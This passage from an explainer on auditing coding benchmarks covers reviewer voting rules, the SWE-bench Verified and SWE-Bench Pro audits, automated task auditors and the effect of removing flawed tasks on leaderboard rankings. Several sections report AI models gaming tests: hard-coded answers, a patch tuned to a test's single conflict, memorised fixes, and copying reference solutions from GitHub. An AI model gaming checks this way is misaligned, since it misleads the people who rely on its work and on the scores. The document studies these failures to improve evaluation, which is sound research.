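| "Show my fridge sensor's readings on a web page" | A page | Keep, and supply simulated readings |
| "Show the readings on a web page built in React" | A React page | Keep if the harness can build it; otherwise remove it as a harness limit |
| "Program my ESP32-S3 to measure the temperature, and make a web page for it" | Firmware and a page | Keep if the harness can test both; otherwise split and label it, or remove it |
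| "Show the temperature on the small screen wired to my ESP32-S3" | Firmware | Remove as outside the claim |

The builder should store each rejected request with the reason for rejecting it. The builder can restore a request for React once the harness supports React. A request for firmware alone should stay out of a web benchmark even if the builder acquires an ESP32-S3 simulator, unless the builder also changes what the score is meant to measure.

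## Who judges the tasks, and how many flaws slip through

A benchmark builder has to check every candidate task for unclear requests, missing files and unsuitable targets. The builder can use people, models or both as judges, and has to decide what happens when they disagree.

### The SWE-bench Verified campaign

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers experienced in Python screen 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Three developers labelled each task separately, making about 5,100 reviews, or 55 per developer.

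OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks themselves and used them to test developers, who had to pass before they could take part. The developers received detailed feedback during training. They were not necessarily experts in the 12 projects, so OpenAI gave them time to get to know each codebase. Without that time, they could easily mistake a project's ordinary conventions for missing requirements.

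Each developer rated the issue text and the fail-to-pass tests on the four-level severity scale and estimated how long the fix would take. They rated the tests mainly on whether they would reject valid solutions. Developers could report other serious problems in a free-text field, and OpenAI gives the example of a test that is easy to cheat.

A severe rating from any one of the three developers removed a task. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, with 61.1% flagged for unfair tests and 38.3% for underspecified issue text. That left about 539 tasks for a final set of 500. OpenAI kept as many tasks as possible that would take more than an hour, and chose the rest at random.

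### One objection or a majority

WebCoderBench's three experts also reviewed every request, but Liu and colleagues let the majority decide. If one expert does not recognise a game that the other two know, the request stays in, whereas OpenAI's rule would remove it. A majority vote therefore suits a benchmark meant to preserve the variety of real requests.

The experts marked each request only as usable or not usable, so their labels do not separate slight doubts from serious ones. OpenAI's annotators rated severity on four levels, and because OpenAI published the annotations, anyone can recount them under a more lenient rule.

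The effect of the voting rule is easy to calculate if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. When each of three reviewers flags a task with probability p, the chance of removing it is:

at least one flag: 1 − (1 − p)³

at least two flags: 3p²(1 − p) + p³

Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks, as in the earlier illustration, but catches 80% of flawed ones instead of 70%. Removal after one flag still drops 27.1% of the sound tasks and now catches 99.2% of the flawed ones, while a majority vote drops 2.8% and catches 89.6%. For 1,000 candidate tasks, of which 300 are flawed, the results are roughly as follows:

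| Rule | Sound tasks dropped | Flawed tasks caught | Sound tasks left | Flawed tasks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer works alone | 70 | 240 | 630 | 60 |
| Any one of three flags the task | 190 | 298 | 510 | 2 |
| Two of three flag it | 20 | 269 | 680 | 31 |
| All three flag it | 1 | 154 | 699 | 146 |

Compared with a majority vote, the one-flag rule removes 29 more flawed tasks but also 170 more sound ones, about six sound tasks for each additional flawed one. A builder with thousands of spare GitHub issues may accept that loss. It is harder to justify for a few hundred real requests, especially if the lost tasks are mostly of one kind.

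Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent. OpenAI's developers had the same training and instructions, and all of them studied the reference solution before they rated the issue. Some flaws are also hard to see, as when a reviewer may have to trace every name in a test file to find that one of them is missing from the request.

Suppose 40 of the 300 flawed tasks have a flaw that no reviewer would notice, but each reviewer still catches 240 flawed tasks overall. The one-flag rule then leaves 40 flawed tasks instead of 2, and the majority vote leaves 44 instead of 31. If the mistakes on sound tasks remain independent, the one-flag rule still drops 170 more sound tasks than the majority vote, but catches only about four more flawed ones. More reviewers of the same kind would not catch the 40, so the builder needs a different kind of check, such as running several correct solutions through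 the tests.

### Flaws that survived in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from the screened set. OpenAI chose the tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

The audit confirmed serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the flaw is what OpenAI calls a narrow test, which requires a particular implementation detail. In 26, it is a wide test, which checks functions that the request does not mention. The other seven have assorted problems.

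The task pylint-4551, which concerns a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of the classes in a program, has a narrow test. A user reports that the tool ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and wants the output to show "a : String". The developers' fix added a helper function named get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, and the hidden tests import that function by name. If a patch reads the type hints correctly but has no function with that name, the test file crashes before it can check anything.

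The test could have checked the diagram instead, which is what the user asked about, or the builder could have included the function's name in the request. Both fixes are easy once someone notices the import.

The tests for sympy-18199 check more than the task describes. The function nthroot_mod finds whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, it misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. With a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, both 0⁵ and 289 leave a remainder of 0, so the function should return 0. The developers' pull request fixed three issues and also made the function work when p is not a prime number. The tests cover all three issues, although the task description includes only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the other tests.

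The request in this task is clear, so a reviewer looking for vague wording would have no reason to object. A simple program could have caught the problem by listing the issues each pull request closes and flagging any that the request leaves out.

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Independent reviewers with the error rates in the example above would have let through far fewer flawed tasks. At those rates, removing 68.3% of tasks implies that about 57% of the original tasks were flawed and that only 1.4% of the kept tasks would be.

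The gap could have several causes. The reviewers may have been less accurate than in the example. If they were independent and wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks, each would have had to miss about 43% of flawed ones to leave 16.4%. They may also have tended to miss the same flaws. Or the two campaigns may have applied different standards, since the 2024 scale tolerated tests that reject unusual solutions, and a reviewer could have considered a patch without a separate helper function unusual. The published annotations would help distinguish these explanations because they show whether the reviewers gave such tests a 0 or a 1.

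### SWE-Bench Pro: rewriting instead of removing

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, of which 731 tasks are public. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe how they tried to prevent underspecification by adding information to the requests. The model receives up to three texts for each task:

- **A problem statement.** People rewrite the material from the original issue, commits and pull request in the style of an issue, and fill in missing information.
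- **Requirements.** This is a list of the behaviour that the solution needs, based on the tests and the gold patch. If a test looks for an exact error message, for example, the list includes that message.
- **An interface, where relevant.** It names the new classes and functions that the tests call.

An interface would have made pylint-4551 fair, because it would have told the model to write a function named get_annotation.

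The builders also screened the tests. They ran the reference solution several times and dropped tasks with inconsistent results. People then removed individual tests that were irrelevant to the request or too broad, and dropped any task that had no tests left.

Deng and colleagues say that the requirements describe behaviour without prescribing how to implement it, but their own example prescribes some of the implementation. The task is to let Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue of books, fetch missing details from Google Books. The requirements specify the new function's name, the file it belongs in, and the existing function it should use to save the results. This makes the tests fairer, but it also settles some design decisions that a developer would normally make.

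When the researchers supplied only the problem statement, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drops to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. The models also lost useful hints about the design, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from unfair grading. Still, the results contradict the paper's statement that agents should be able to solve each task from the problem statement alone.

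In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter first analyzed the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways.

In one review, agents built on Codex inspected each task's code, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts. They repeated this several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task, and had to form their own opinion from the request, the tests and the gold patch before they could see the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

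The agents and the engineers largely agreed on which tasks were flawed, but they often disagreed about what was wrong with them. Their categories overlapped in 74% of cases. The engineers were more likely to find several problems in one task. The two groups differed most over tests that check too little of what the request asks for. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

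OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the first filter passed, so any flaws it missed are still uncounted. The estimate also isn't directly comparable with the 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI audited only the tasks in that benchmark that one model often failed, whereas the filter for SWE-Bench Pro started from the whole public set.

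OpenAI also renamed two categories between the audits: narrow tests became "overly strict tests", and wide tests became "underspecified prompts". The second new name attributes the problem to the prompt instead of the tests, though the mismatch between them is the same. Readers need to account for the new names when comparing the two audits by category.

### Models that audit tasks

OpenAI's agents worked with people throughout. Two measures help a builder decide how far to rely on a model alone. Recall is the share of known flaws that the model finds, and when it is low, flawed tasks stay in the benchmark. Precision is the share of the model's findings that are real. If it is low, reviewers waste time on false findings or, if nobody checks them, sound tasks are removed.

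Auto Benchmark Audit, built by Wang and colleagues, uses one agent to gather a task's files and another to inspect them with ordinary command-line tools. The second agent can also use logs of earlier attempts. It rates each problem as major or minor, cites the file containing the evidence, and suggests a repair. Using only the task files, the system reported a major problem in 14.1% of 5,041 tasks from 24 coding benchmarks.

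The most independent test of Auto Benchmark Audit's accuracy comes from Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had prepared a set of repairs without seeing the audit. The researchers split these repairs into 21 separate issues. Auto Benchmark Audit found 14 of them exactly (66.7% recall) and came close on another three. Of its 24 findings on the repaired tasks, 58.3% exactly matched an issue on the maintainers' list. Its true precision may be higher, because the maintainers may have missed some real flaws.

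The researchers also checked samples by hand. Of 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks, they confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least partly. For SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor could read logs, they fully confirmed 92% of 25 major findings, though the true figure could be as low as about 75% because the sample is so small. The auditor also flagged pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 without searching the web, fetching the pull requests or querying the projects' git histories.

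Of the tasks in which the auditor found a major flaw with the help of logs, it gave an average of only 53% a major rating from the files alone. A builder can run the cheaper files-only audit before any model has attempted the benchmark, but should repeat the audit with logs once they are available.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method called BenchGuard. It gives a model the task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment description in a single prompt and asks it to look for inconsistencies among them. For example, it found a flaw in a task that required the agent to save a list of drugs as SMILES strings, a notation for chemical structures. The grading script searched the list for the drugs' ordinary names, so an answer that followed the instructions would fail. The task had already been through several rounds of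 human review.

The researchers tested BenchGuard on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Experts had independently revised 17 of the tasks, correcting 24 issues. The table gives the exact matches with the experts' corrections, along with Auto Benchmark Audit's results on the same tasks.

| Auditor | Issues found, out of 24 | Recall | Share of findings that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard with Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 54.2% | 38.7% |
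| Auto Benchmark Audit with Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| BenchGuard with five models combined | 20 | 83.3% | Not reported |

The two tools differ by only two issues, too few to establish that one is better. Combining five models had a larger effect. This applies the one-flag rule to models, so an issue counts as found if any of the five reports it. The combined list is longer to check, since the five models produced 383 findings for 50 tasks, many of them duplicates.

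The five models individually found between 8 and 13 of the 24 issues. If their misses had been independent, only about one issue would have been missed by all five. All five missed the same four issues, which suggests that models, too, tend to miss the same things, although 24 issues is a small sample.

Tu and colleagues do not call the share of matching findings precision, because the experts' list is incomplete. In one task, the reference program silently discards two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not corrected it, so the finding counts as a mismatch. The researchers suggest that someone who knows why the samples were unsuitable may not notice that the instruction leaves this out.

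However, the researchers reviewed all 272 findings that did not match the experts' corrections and judged only 24 to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies. Merging duplicates reduced these to five problems. The other 248 findings included warnings about scoring, questions of scientific judgement and minor clarifications. A builder who removed every task that a model flagged would therefore lose many sound ones.

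Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard on scientific data analysis tasks, which usually consist of one question and one script. They leave benchmarks built on whole code repositories for future work. BenchGuard may be less accurate on these because much of what a developer needs to know is spread across the codebase and would not fit in one prompt.

### Runs that pass without doing the job

An audit that starts from failures can find tasks that reject correct solutions, but not tasks that accept incorrect ones, because those produce passes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified began with tasks that o3 often failed. If a task's tests were so weak that almost any patch would pass, o3 would have solved it consistently and the engineers would never have seen it. This kind of audit also misses unfair tasks that a model passes because it has memorised the solution.

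Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, examined passing runs instead. They collected 8,862 runs by recent models on five benchmarks, of which 4,487 had passed. For each passing run, their tool TestJack works as follows:

1. An agent divides the request into separate requirements and records which of them the official tests check.
2. It searches the model's patch for missing behaviour, for code that the tests never run, and for tricks such as hard-coded answers.
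3. For each suspected fault, it writes a new test. The test must fail on the model's patch and pass on the gold patch.
4. A second agent reads the request and rejects any test for behaviour that the request doesn't call for.

If at least one new test survives, TestJack treats the pass as false. The gold patch guards against wrong tests, and the fourth step guards against tests that fail a patch only because it differs from the gold patch.

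| Benchmark | Passing runs | False passes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SkillsBench, selected tasks | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon, selected tasks | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

One of the false passes is on a SWE-Bench Pro task for Navidrome, a music server. The task is to make the server track the image files that belong to each album, which requires, among other changes, a new database column for the files' locations. GPT-5.6-sol wrote code that finds the images but did not create the column, so the server has nowhere to store the locations. The patch passed because the benchmark runs only one test, and the only changed check in that test is whether a folder scan finds "cover.jpg". Navidrome's own storage tests fail on the patch with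 an error about the missing column, but the benchmark does not run them.

The official test left seven of the task's eight listed requirements unchecked. Deng and colleagues added such lists to give models every requirement that the tests check. But when the tests cover only a small part of a list, a patch can miss most of the requirements and still pass. Removing tests that are too broad can have a similar effect, since fewer checks remain to catch an incomplete patch. A reviewer therefore has to confirm that every check has a basis in the request and that every important requirement is checked.

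This may also explain part of the difference between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, since a patch has more requirements to violate in a long list than in a short bug report. The comparison is otherwise fairly even because all the runs on both benchmarks came from GPT-5.6-sol. Weak tests are not confined to material from GitHub, since DeepSWE has a high rate and its tasks and tests were written from scratch.

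Auto Benchmark Audit does look for tests that accept wrong answers, so Yao and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that auditors like it correct unfair failures but leave false passes in place. Their experiments still support the broader point that reading a task in advance reveals only some of the ways a wrong answer can pass. On three of the benchmarks, when TestJack wrote its extra tests before seeing any patches, it caught only 13.4% of the false passes it had found by examining each run.

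TestJack's verdicts are easier to check than most, because anyone can rerun the new test on both patches. The weak point is that a model decides whether the request requires the behaviour being tested. In another SWE-Bench Pro task, users of Open Library can move their notes from one book to another, and the code must report how many notes it failed to move. GPT-5.6-sol's patch always reports one failure if there is any conflict, and the official test contains exactly one conflict. The researchers decline to infer the model's intent, although this looks like cheating, because the request contains the words "one failure". They rely on two other tests, which show that the patch leaves behind notes it could have moved and can still delete notes it should keep.

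The method also depends on the gold patch. If the developers forgot something that the request requires, any new test for it fails on the gold patch, so TestJack discards the test. The method doesn't help with unfair failures either, because it examines only passing runs.

When a request only implies a requirement and more than half of the models with passing runs leave out that behaviour, TestJack attributes the omission to the request and does not count it against the patch. In one DeepSWE task, a text display must report whether it is "following the end" of its content. The request doesn't specify what the display should report when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 patches reported true, while the gold patch reports false. It is sensible not to fail the patches here, but the rule can also excuse patches that miss a clear requirement, if most models neglect it.

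By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have underspecified requests. They do not all need to be removed, because the official tests don't check the missing details, so the original grading is fair on those points. The tasks would become unfair only if the maintainers added TestJack's tests without clarifying the requests.

### Dividing the work between people and models

Cost limits how often a builder can use each method. BenchGuard's five models audited 50 tasks for $14.38, about 29 cents per task. TestJack's full examination cost roughly $9 per passing run on the three benchmarks for which Yao and colleagues give costs. A cheaper version examines a few runs of each task and applies the resulting tests to the task's other runs. It found 72.4% of the false passes that the full examination found, at 15.4% of the cost. However, the full examination confirmed only 49.2% of the cheaper version's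 rejections, so the cheaper version is better for finding suspicious tasks than for correcting scores.

For Cookie-Bench, Yang and colleagues used a model for routine screening, while experts decided borderline cases and reviewed a sample of the earlier decisions. If that sample includes rejected requests, the experts can find sound tasks that the model dropped as well as flawed ones that it kept.

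A builder can also re-examine a task after its first flag instead of removing it, as OpenAI did in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. In the example with 1,000 tasks and independent reviewers, the one-flag rule sends 190 sound and 298 flawed tasks to a second team. Suppose this team confirms 98% of the real flaws and rejects 90% of the false alarms, which is plausible if each flag comes with specific evidence, such as the name of an imported function. The benchmark then loses 19 sound tasks and keeps about eight flawed ones. A majority vote loses about as many sound tasks but keeps 31 flawed ones.

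The second team sees only flagged tasks, so the builder should also give it a random sample of unflagged ones. The sample should include both tasks that models pass and tasks they fail, and the reviewers should read some of the passing patches. If they find no flaws in 100 randomly chosen tasks, up to about 3% of the unflagged tasks could still be flawed.

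## How removing tasks changes scores and rankings

Once a benchmark builder has identified the flawed tasks, three numbers determine what removing them does to a model's score. They are f, the share of tasks that are flawed; p, the model's pass rate on the sound tasks; and g, its pass rate on the flawed ones. With the flawed tasks included:

observed score = (1 − f)p + fg

If the builder removes every flawed task and nothing else, the score becomes p, so the change is:

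p − observed score = f(p − g)

Removal therefore raises the score of a model that does worse on flawed tasks than on sound ones, and lowers the score of a model that does better on them. Models with different values of g gain different amounts, which can change their order. Suppose 30% of the tasks are flawed:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on sound tasks (p) | 90% | 80% |
| Pass rate on flawed tasks (g) | 10% | 40% |
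| Score with the flawed tasks | 66% | 68% |
| Score after removal | 90% | 80% |

Before the flawed tasks are removed, Model B leads because its 30-point advantage on them outweighs Model A's 10-point advantage on the more numerous sound tasks. In general, the less able model, B, leads when f(g_B − g_A) > (1 − f)(p_A − p_B), where f is the share of tasks that are flawed, g is a model's pass rate on flawed tasks, and p is its pass rate on sound ones. With the current share of flawed tasks and the same pass rates on sound tasks, Model B needs an advantage of more than 23 points on the flawed ones to lead. If only 10% of the tasks were flawed, it would need more than 90 points, so a small share of flawed tasks can rarely reverse a clear difference in ability.

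In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) asked two language models to judge whether the tests in SWE-bench Verified would reject a reasonable correct fix. Both models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23.4%). The top 30 submissions on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Weighted by the number of tasks in each group, their average score is 74.7%, so removing the flagged tasks would raise it by about 13 points.

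### How models pass flawed tasks

Flawed tasks can change a ranking only if some models pass them, and in practice models pass many. OpenAI reports a best pass rate of 80.3% on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. Solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so at least 10 or so of the best model's points must come from broken tasks, which means it passed roughly a third of them or more.

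Some of those tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. When a test requires a detail that the request leaves out, a model may still pass if it remembers that detail. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a new parameter, "edit_only", that the request does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, and decided to implement it.

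To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to try different approaches, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced details of the original fix for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a request and its fix from the task's identifier alone. OpenAI gives examples but no rates, so g can't be calculated for any model from this experiment.

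Memorisation also helps models pass sound tasks, and removing flawed tasks does not remove this advantage. But a capable model can solve a sound task without having memorised it, while it has few other ways to pass a test that requires an unguessable name. Memorisation should therefore raise g more than p, and by different amounts for models with different training data. Some developers filter for memorisation separately. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic excluded tasks that showed signs of memorisation from its headline SWE-bench scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

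A model with internet access can also look up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. It solved only 237 of those tasks when the researchers blocked GitHub.

Flawed tasks with lenient tests can instead inflate scores, since a model may pass them more often than sound tasks. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of these patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. If a benchmark builder removes only the tasks that reject correct work, the inflation from lenient tests remains, so the new scores may be further from the truth than the old ones.

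### GPT-4o's score on SWE-bench Verified

The best-known before-and-after result dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of SWE-bench, it reported that GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of the screened one, using the best publicly available agent software of the time.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how GPT-4o did on the tasks that the screening would remove. OpenAI's reviewers kept 31.7% of the tasks they examined. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks they would keep, those tasks contributed about 10.5 points to its original score. The other 5.5 points, about a third of its original successes, came from tasks the reviewers would discard, which implies that GPT-4o solved about 8% of those. Some of the discarded tasks were probably sound, because OpenAI's removal rule was strict.

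The score could also have risen because the remaining tasks were easier. OpenAI estimated that 22.2% of the original tasks, or about 377 of the 1,699 that reviewers examined, would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. Only 45 such tasks are in SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI included as many as it could. The filtering kept about 12% of the long tasks, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones.

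OpenAI compared pass rates within four difficulty bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. If the screened set merely contained more short tasks, the pass rate within each band would stay the same. OpenAI found that these rates stayed roughly the same in SWE-bench Lite, the smaller set of easier tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, they rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which contain the most tasks.

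This comparison rules out a simple shift from one band to another, but tasks within a band also vary in difficulty. Suppose the band from 15 minutes to an hour has 100 tasks, all of them sound. A model solves 40% of the half that take about 20 minutes and 20% of the half that take about 50 minutes, so its pass rate for the band is 30%. If the reviewers find the longer tasks more ambiguous and remove 40 of them but only 10 of the shorter ones, the pass rate on the remaining 50 rises to 36%. OpenAI presents a similar result as evidence that impossible tasks were removed, but none of the tasks removed in this example were impossible.

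Ambiguity and difficulty are probably correlated within the bands, since screening kept a much smaller share of long tasks than of short ones. The difficulty labels are also estimates, so some two-hour tasks will be in the one-hour band. The more pass rates vary within a band, the more of the rise this can explain. In the example, even removing every longer task would raise the rate only to 40%, the model's pass rate on the shorter ones.

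A stronger test keeps the tasks and patches the same and changes only the grading. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the unfair requirements in the tests they had flagged, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Task difficulty cannot explain this result, because the patches were unchanged.

Loosening a test may also let wrong patches pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had previously failed passed. Some of the 61% may therefore be undeserved, but the large difference between the two groups supports OpenAI's view that unfair tests were lowering scores. The difference doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's rise was due to removing unfair tests, because the experiment used recent submissions and only tasks that remained after OpenAI's screening.

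### Scores and ranks after an automated audit

Wang and colleagues used the findings of Auto Benchmark Audit to recalculate the public leaderboards for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. They report average increases of 9.9% and 9.6%, respectively. These are almost certainly percentage points, not relative increases, because their chart of average changes is labelled in points and the changes in their leaderboard tables are the new score minus the old one. For example, a rise from 79.2% to 90.8% is listed as +11.6%, whereas the relative increase would be 14.6%.

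The researchers applied two removal rules. The broad rule, which Wang and colleagues call "strict", removes tasks with minor or major flaws. The narrow rule, which they call "conservative", removes only tasks with major flaws. The table shows the results for the 15 highest-scoring submissions after removal.

| | SWE-bench Verified, broad rule | SWE-bench Verified, narrow rule | Terminal-Bench 2, broad rule | Terminal-Bench 2, narrow rule |
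|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 11.8 points | 4.9 points | 10.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Largest rise in rank | 8 places | 2 places | 7 places | 5 places |
| Largest fall in rank | 8 places | 4 places | 7 places | 3 places |

The gains for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 under the broad rule are slightly higher than the overall averages of 9.9 and 9.6, partly because submissions that gained a lot were more likely to reach the top 15. The researchers also recalculated scores for SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DABstep, a data analysis benchmark. Removing the flagged tasks raised the average score on all five benchmarks, by as much as 12.8 points on DABstep under the broad rule.

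On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of rule accounts for about seven points of the top submissions' average gain. The auditor defines a minor flaw as a gap that a competent developer can close with some work, such as consulting documentation or the project's history. Closing such gaps is part of the skill many coding benchmarks are meant to measure. The minor findings were also less reliable. When people checked a sample of 30, they fully confirmed 63%, compared with 73% of the major findings. The broad rule therefore probably makes the benchmark easier as well as fairer.

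Terminal-Bench 2 has a real reversal like the one between Models A and B. The agent ForgeCode, using GPT-5.4, originally scored 81.8%, and Terminus-KIRA, using Claude Opus 4.6, scored 74.7%. After the flagged tasks were removed under the broad rule, they scored 87.5% and 88.4%. If the auditor flagged a third of the tasks, ForgeCode must have passed about 70% of those and Terminus-KIRA about 47%. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. ForgeCode may have been better at finding details that the requests left out, or it may have benefited from earlier exposure to the tasks.

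### Rank changes and chance

Other rank changes in these tables mean much less. The agent Warp, 11th on SWE-bench Verified, rises to fourth under the broad rule but falls to 15th under the narrow one. Under the broad rule, only 0.8 points separate fifth place from 15th, a difference of at most four tasks. Removing almost any large group of tasks would reorder scores that close together.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the top ten submissions to SWE-bench Verified span only 3.6 points, and adjacent submissions differ by at most 1.4 points. A statistical test designed for this comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more. No two of the ten submissions differ significantly, so their published order is weak evidence of which is better.

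The researchers then used the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* to correct the results of the top 30 submissions. This reversed the order of eight of the 18 pairs of neighbouring submissions with different scores. For comparison, they also cancelled the same share of passes at random. This too reversed about eight pairs, and most trials reversed between four and 11. A change in rankings alone is therefore not evidence that flawed tasks had favoured the wrong models.

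The correction did, however, reduce the number of submissions that the statistical test could not separate from the leader, from 23 of 30 to five. The stronger tests had rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of a submission's passing patches, a wider range than chance would produce.

Wang and colleagues do not compare their rank changes with those caused by random removals. A benchmark builder can easily run this check by deleting the same number of tasks at random, recalculating the ranks, and repeating this many times. If removing the flagged tasks changes the ranks no more than the random deletions do, the builder should not attribute the new order to the flaws.

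### Removal and repair on Terminal-Bench

Repairing flawed tasks gives a different score from removing them, because repaired tasks still count. If a fraction f of the tasks is repaired, and a model's pass rate is r on those tasks and p on the rest, its new score is (1 − f)p + fr. This is lower than p, the score after removal, when the repaired tasks are harder for the model than the rest.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Benchmarks as Software*) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 to make version 2.1, then ran 19 agents on both versions. Of the repaired tasks, 19 were rated hard, seven medium and two easy, so removing all 28 instead would have made the benchmark easier as well as fairer.

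The repairs changed individual scores by up to 12 points. Five tasks, whose pass rates rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, account for 62.7% of the total change on the repaired tasks. The old tests had often rejected agents' valid solutions to these five tasks. Other repairs made the tests stricter and lowered pass rates.

Two agents that had scored below 40% did slightly worse on the new version, since making a hard task solvable does little for an agent that would fail it anyway. The ranking changed little. No agent moved more than three places, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order.

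These results suggest that much of the change after tasks are removed may come from losing hard tasks rather than from correcting unfair grades. The comparison with Auto Benchmark Audit is rough because the two teams studied different agents and partly overlapping sets of flawed tasks.

### Choosing tasks by their results

Reviewers often start with the tasks that a strong model fails, because those tasks are the most likely to have unfair tests. This is efficient, but it can favour that model, even if every task they remove is flawed.

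Suppose two equally able models each solve 400 of 500 tasks. Reviewers examine the 100 tasks that the first model failed, correctly identify 30 as flawed, and remove them. The first model now scores 400 out of 470, or 85.1%. If the second model passed 12 of the removed tasks, it now scores 388 out of 470, or 82.6%. The first model gains an unearned lead because the reviewers checked only the tasks it had failed.

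OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. This was enough to show that the benchmark had serious problems, which was the audit's purpose. But removing only the 82 flawed tasks it found and then ranking o3 against other models would give o3 an advantage.

An auditor that reads records of past attempts could introduce a similar bias. Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing audits with and without the records. On most benchmarks, the audit with records flagged at least as many tasks that an agent had passed as the audit without them, so its extra findings were not confined to failures. The auditor could still be somewhat more likely to flag a task that an agent failed than an identical one that it passed. A benchmark builder can avoid this problem by using one group of models to find the flaws and comparing the scores of a different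 group.

Benchmark builders who remove tasks only on published evidence have less freedom to favour a particular model, such as by dropping the tasks their own model fails, though this does not correct any bias in the earlier audits. *One to More, More to One* (2026) reduced SWE-Bench Pro from 731 tasks to 618, removing only those for which an earlier audit had released evidence about the individual task. It removed 83 for specification problems with mechanical evidence, 26 because two families of models had found the request underspecified, three because the reference patch failed, and one because of a mismatch that OpenAI had reported.

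### Keeping only solved tasks

Another common shortcut is to keep only tasks that at least one model has solved, which removes many impossible tasks without review. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, compared with 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved. But some of the unsolved tasks they did not flag may simply be hard.

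The rule also raises scores without any improvement in the models. Dong and colleagues found that the top ten submissions together solve 91% of SWE-bench Verified. If a builder removed the other 9%, a score of 80% among the ten would become 87.9%. The order of the ten would not change, but any other model, existing or future, would get no credit for the removed tasks it could solve.

Some unsolved tasks need only a clearer request. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues report on 27 repaired instructions, including 18 for tasks that every earlier combination of model and agent software had failed. After the repairs, all the leading systems solved 15 of these 18 tasks. A rule that kept only tasks solved before the repairs would have removed all 18.

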